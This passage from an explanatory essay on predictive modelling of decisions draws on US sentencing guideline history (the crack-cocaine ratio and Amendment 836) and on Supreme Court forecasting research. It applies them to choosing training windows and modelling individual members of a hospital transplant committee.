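The Commission had found this fault by 1995 through its own research, not through judges' overrulings. The guidelines were still binding then, and the Commission proposed treating the two forms of cocaine equally. Congress rejected the change and took no action on the Commission's reports of 1997 and 2002. In November 2007, a month before the Court's decision, the Commission modestly reduced crack sentences, leaving them two to five times as long as those for powder. The Commission had therefore known about the fault for 12 years but could not fully correct it.

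*Kimbrough* let judges act on that knowledge in individual cases. According to *Kimbrough, Spears, and Categorical Rejection*, the Court's later decision in *Spears* let them reject the ratio categorically, without finding anything unusual about the defendant. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Drug Trafficking Offenses* reports that the share of crack sentences that fell below the guideline range without the prosecution's support rose to 30.9% in the summer of 2010. That August, Congress cut the ratio for minimum sentences to 18 to 1, and the Commission lowered the guidelines to match. The share remained well below its peak during 2011, and the Commission thought the lower penalties might be the reason.

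After repairing a model, developers should hope to see roughly this pattern, with fewer overrulings in the cases the repair affects. They should also check the cases it does not affect, because a general increase in deference would reduce overrulings everywhere.

### Removing the named exceptions

Until 2025, the guidelines manual listed many grounds for a departure, such as coercion or duress. Judges first calculated the range, then considered these grounds, then applied the general factors in the law. Amendment 836, which took effect on November 1, 2025, removed the second step and most of the listed grounds. It kept the provision for defendants who help prosecutors.

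By then, judges rarely used the listed grounds on their own initiative. In 2025, they imposed 933 downward departures without the prosecution's support, compared with 11,349 downward variances. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) traces part of the shift to *Irizarry v. United States*, a 2008 decision which held that judges must give advance notice of some departures but not of variances.

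The Commission intends the change to have no effect on sentences. Judges may still rely on any of the deleted grounds, which the Commission planned to preserve in an appendix. The effect on feedback is harder to predict. A judge who departed for duress identified the fact that mattered and an exception the Commission had already accepted. A judge who grants a variance may cite only "the history and characteristics of the defendant", which could mean duress, a difficult childhood or an objection to the guideline. Unless judges add details, the Commission will find it harder to tell an accepted exception from a fault in the guideline.

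It could recover much of this by sorting judges' written reasons into the old categories. Its records have improved in one respect, because it now reports the plea type for every case, including those within the range.

The Commission has not always treated variances as a reason to change its advice. In *No More Math Without Subtraction*, federal defenders criticize an earlier revision that told judges not to give personal characteristics "excessive weight". The defenders saw the revision partly as an attempt to control variances. If judges had followed that instruction, they would have agreed with the guidelines more often, even if the guidelines had undervalued those characteristics.

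How often judges use a provision can also mislead about its importance. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Simplification* (2026) describes a review of 298 facts about crimes that change the offense level, after which the Commission deleted 26 that judges seldom applied. This shortens the manual, but a rare fact can still decide the right sentence when it occurs, so judges will have to allow for the deleted ones themselves. Before removing a rare fact from a transplant model, developers should check how it affects the cases where it appears.

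In August 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) made evaluating the guidelines a priority for the coming year and announced regional public meetings to gather feedback. The meetings can collect reasons that aren't recorded on forms, but they can't replace an independent standard for what the right sentences are. Nearly 40 years of data on agreement haven't supplied that standard.

Current sentences can't supply it either, because judges must begin with the guideline range, which contaminates their sentences as labels. The sentences the Commission studied in the 1980s did not have this problem because they predated the guidelines.

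### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman had cleaner labels in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (2017). They built a model to predict more than 240,000 votes by individual justices and the outcomes of 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of questions about the case. The researchers updated it as they moved through the Court's annual terms, and it predicted each decision using only data available beforehand.

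The Supreme Court model predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes correctly. Those figures mean little without a baseline. If a court overturns two-thirds of the rulings it reviews, someone who always predicts reversal will be right two-thirds of the time without knowing anything about the cases. Illinois Tech's *Researchers Predict SCOTUS Decisions With Improved Accuracy* describes one of the researchers' baselines, which predicts the most common result from the previous ten terms.

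Over the most recent century, Katz and colleagues' model beat such a baseline by nearly 5%. The baseline had an unfair advantage because they had tuned it on the same decisions they used to score it. But they also had some hindsight when they designed their own model, because they could already see two centuries of the Court's history, even though the model never used a later decision to predict an earlier one.

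An advantage of this size takes years to confirm, and the court may have a new member by then. Suppose a court decides 60 cases a term, and a model beats a baseline in six of them and loses to it in three. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable about a quarter of the time. After five such terms, with 30 wins and 15 losses, that probability falls to about 2%.

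The model was slightly less accurate on cases than on votes, which suggests that it often mispredicted several justices in the same case. If it predicted each of nine votes correctly 71.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would predict the outcome of about 92% of unanimous cases correctly. Developers who build a separate model of each committee member therefore shouldn't expect the errors to cancel out.

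The Supreme Court record shows that a model can keep predicting a group's decisions for generations while the group's members change. Blackman (2016) wrote that justices come and go and doctrines change, but "our model keeps humming along". However, accuracy averaged over two centuries can hide poor years after a new justice arrives.

Language models can be scored fairly only on Supreme Court decisions issued after their training data end. Their training text probably includes many of the Court's earlier decisions, so they might recall a result instead of predicting it.

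### How far back to train

Including old cases makes an estimate less variable, but the committee's membership may have changed since they were decided. Suppose one type of case comes up 40 times a year, and a committee has long chosen the parent in 60% of them. Then new members join and the rate falls to 40%. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in a model's estimate of the current rate. This error includes both chance and the effect of outdated cases.

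| Cases used | No change | 1 year after | 3 years after | 5 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Last five years | 3 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Last ten years | 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| All years, with decaying weights | 3 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

In the last row, each year counts two-thirds as much as the year after it. When nothing changes, estimates using these weights are as steady as those from a five-year window. After a change, they adapt faster at first. The five-year window catches up once it no longer includes cases from before the change, while the decaying weights still give those cases some weight.

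The best window depends on how much the rate changed. One year after a change of less than about 9 percentage points, the five-year window is still more accurate than the latest year alone. With only 40 cases a year, the random error in a single year's data is larger than the error from including years before a small change.

In the sentencing data, by contrast, the previous year's figure was a better predictor than a longer average. For the share of sentences within the range in each year from 2019 to 2025, repeating the previous year's figure would have missed by 2.8 percentage points on average, and using the average of the previous three years would have missed by 4.4. With tens of thousands of sentences a year, chance barely affects the share, so older years add little except outdated information. Neither method would have predicted the fall of 7.6 points in 2021.

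When a change has a known date, developers should use it. A model of crack cocaine sentences that gave equal weight to every year since 1987 would mix several sets of penalties. Developers could drop the older sentences, or keep them and tell the model which rules applied. Keeping them preserves information that is still useful, such as how judges treat a defendant's age. Decaying weights suit gradual changes that have no clear date.

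Modeling each member separately is useful when some members are replaced and the rest keep voting as before. Suppose three of seven members always choose the parent in some type of case, three never do, and the seventh does so 60% of the time. The committee chooses the parent in 60% of these cases. If the seventh member retires and the successor chooses the parent only 20% of the time, the committee's rate falls to 20%, although six of the seven members are the same. If one of the other six retires and the successor votes the same way as that member did, the rate stays at 60%. A model trained only on the committee's decisions can't distinguish these two retirements in advance.

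A new member has no record, so developers can start from the average of past members and give it the weight of, say, ten votes:

Estimate = (10 × average rate + votes for the parent) / (10 + votes cast)

If the average is 50%, the estimate for the newcomer starts at 50%. After two votes for the parent in ten cases, it is 35%, and after eight in 40, it is 26%. It moves slowly enough that a few unusual cases don't dominate it.

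This approach requires individual votes, preferably those cast privately before the discussion. It also assumes that the other six would vote as before, but a persuasive newcomer might change several minds. Some members may not want their hospital to keep a model of them.

Developers can compare these methods on the log by training every version on the cases available at the end of each past year and scoring its predictions for the next year. The invented committee's five years of cases allow only four such tests, so a complicated scheme could score best by luck. Five years of equally weighted data, with a marker for each change of rules or members, is a reasonable start.

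The replay can only identify the memory that best predicts votes, but a hospital may not want its policy on who gets a kidney to change whenever someone retires from the committee. The Commission started from an average of many judges' sentences partly to make a defendant's punishment depend less on the judge. For the same reason, a hospital that wants its model to learn considered judgment could keep former members' carefully reviewed decisions in the training data, as long as the reasons for those decisions still hold.
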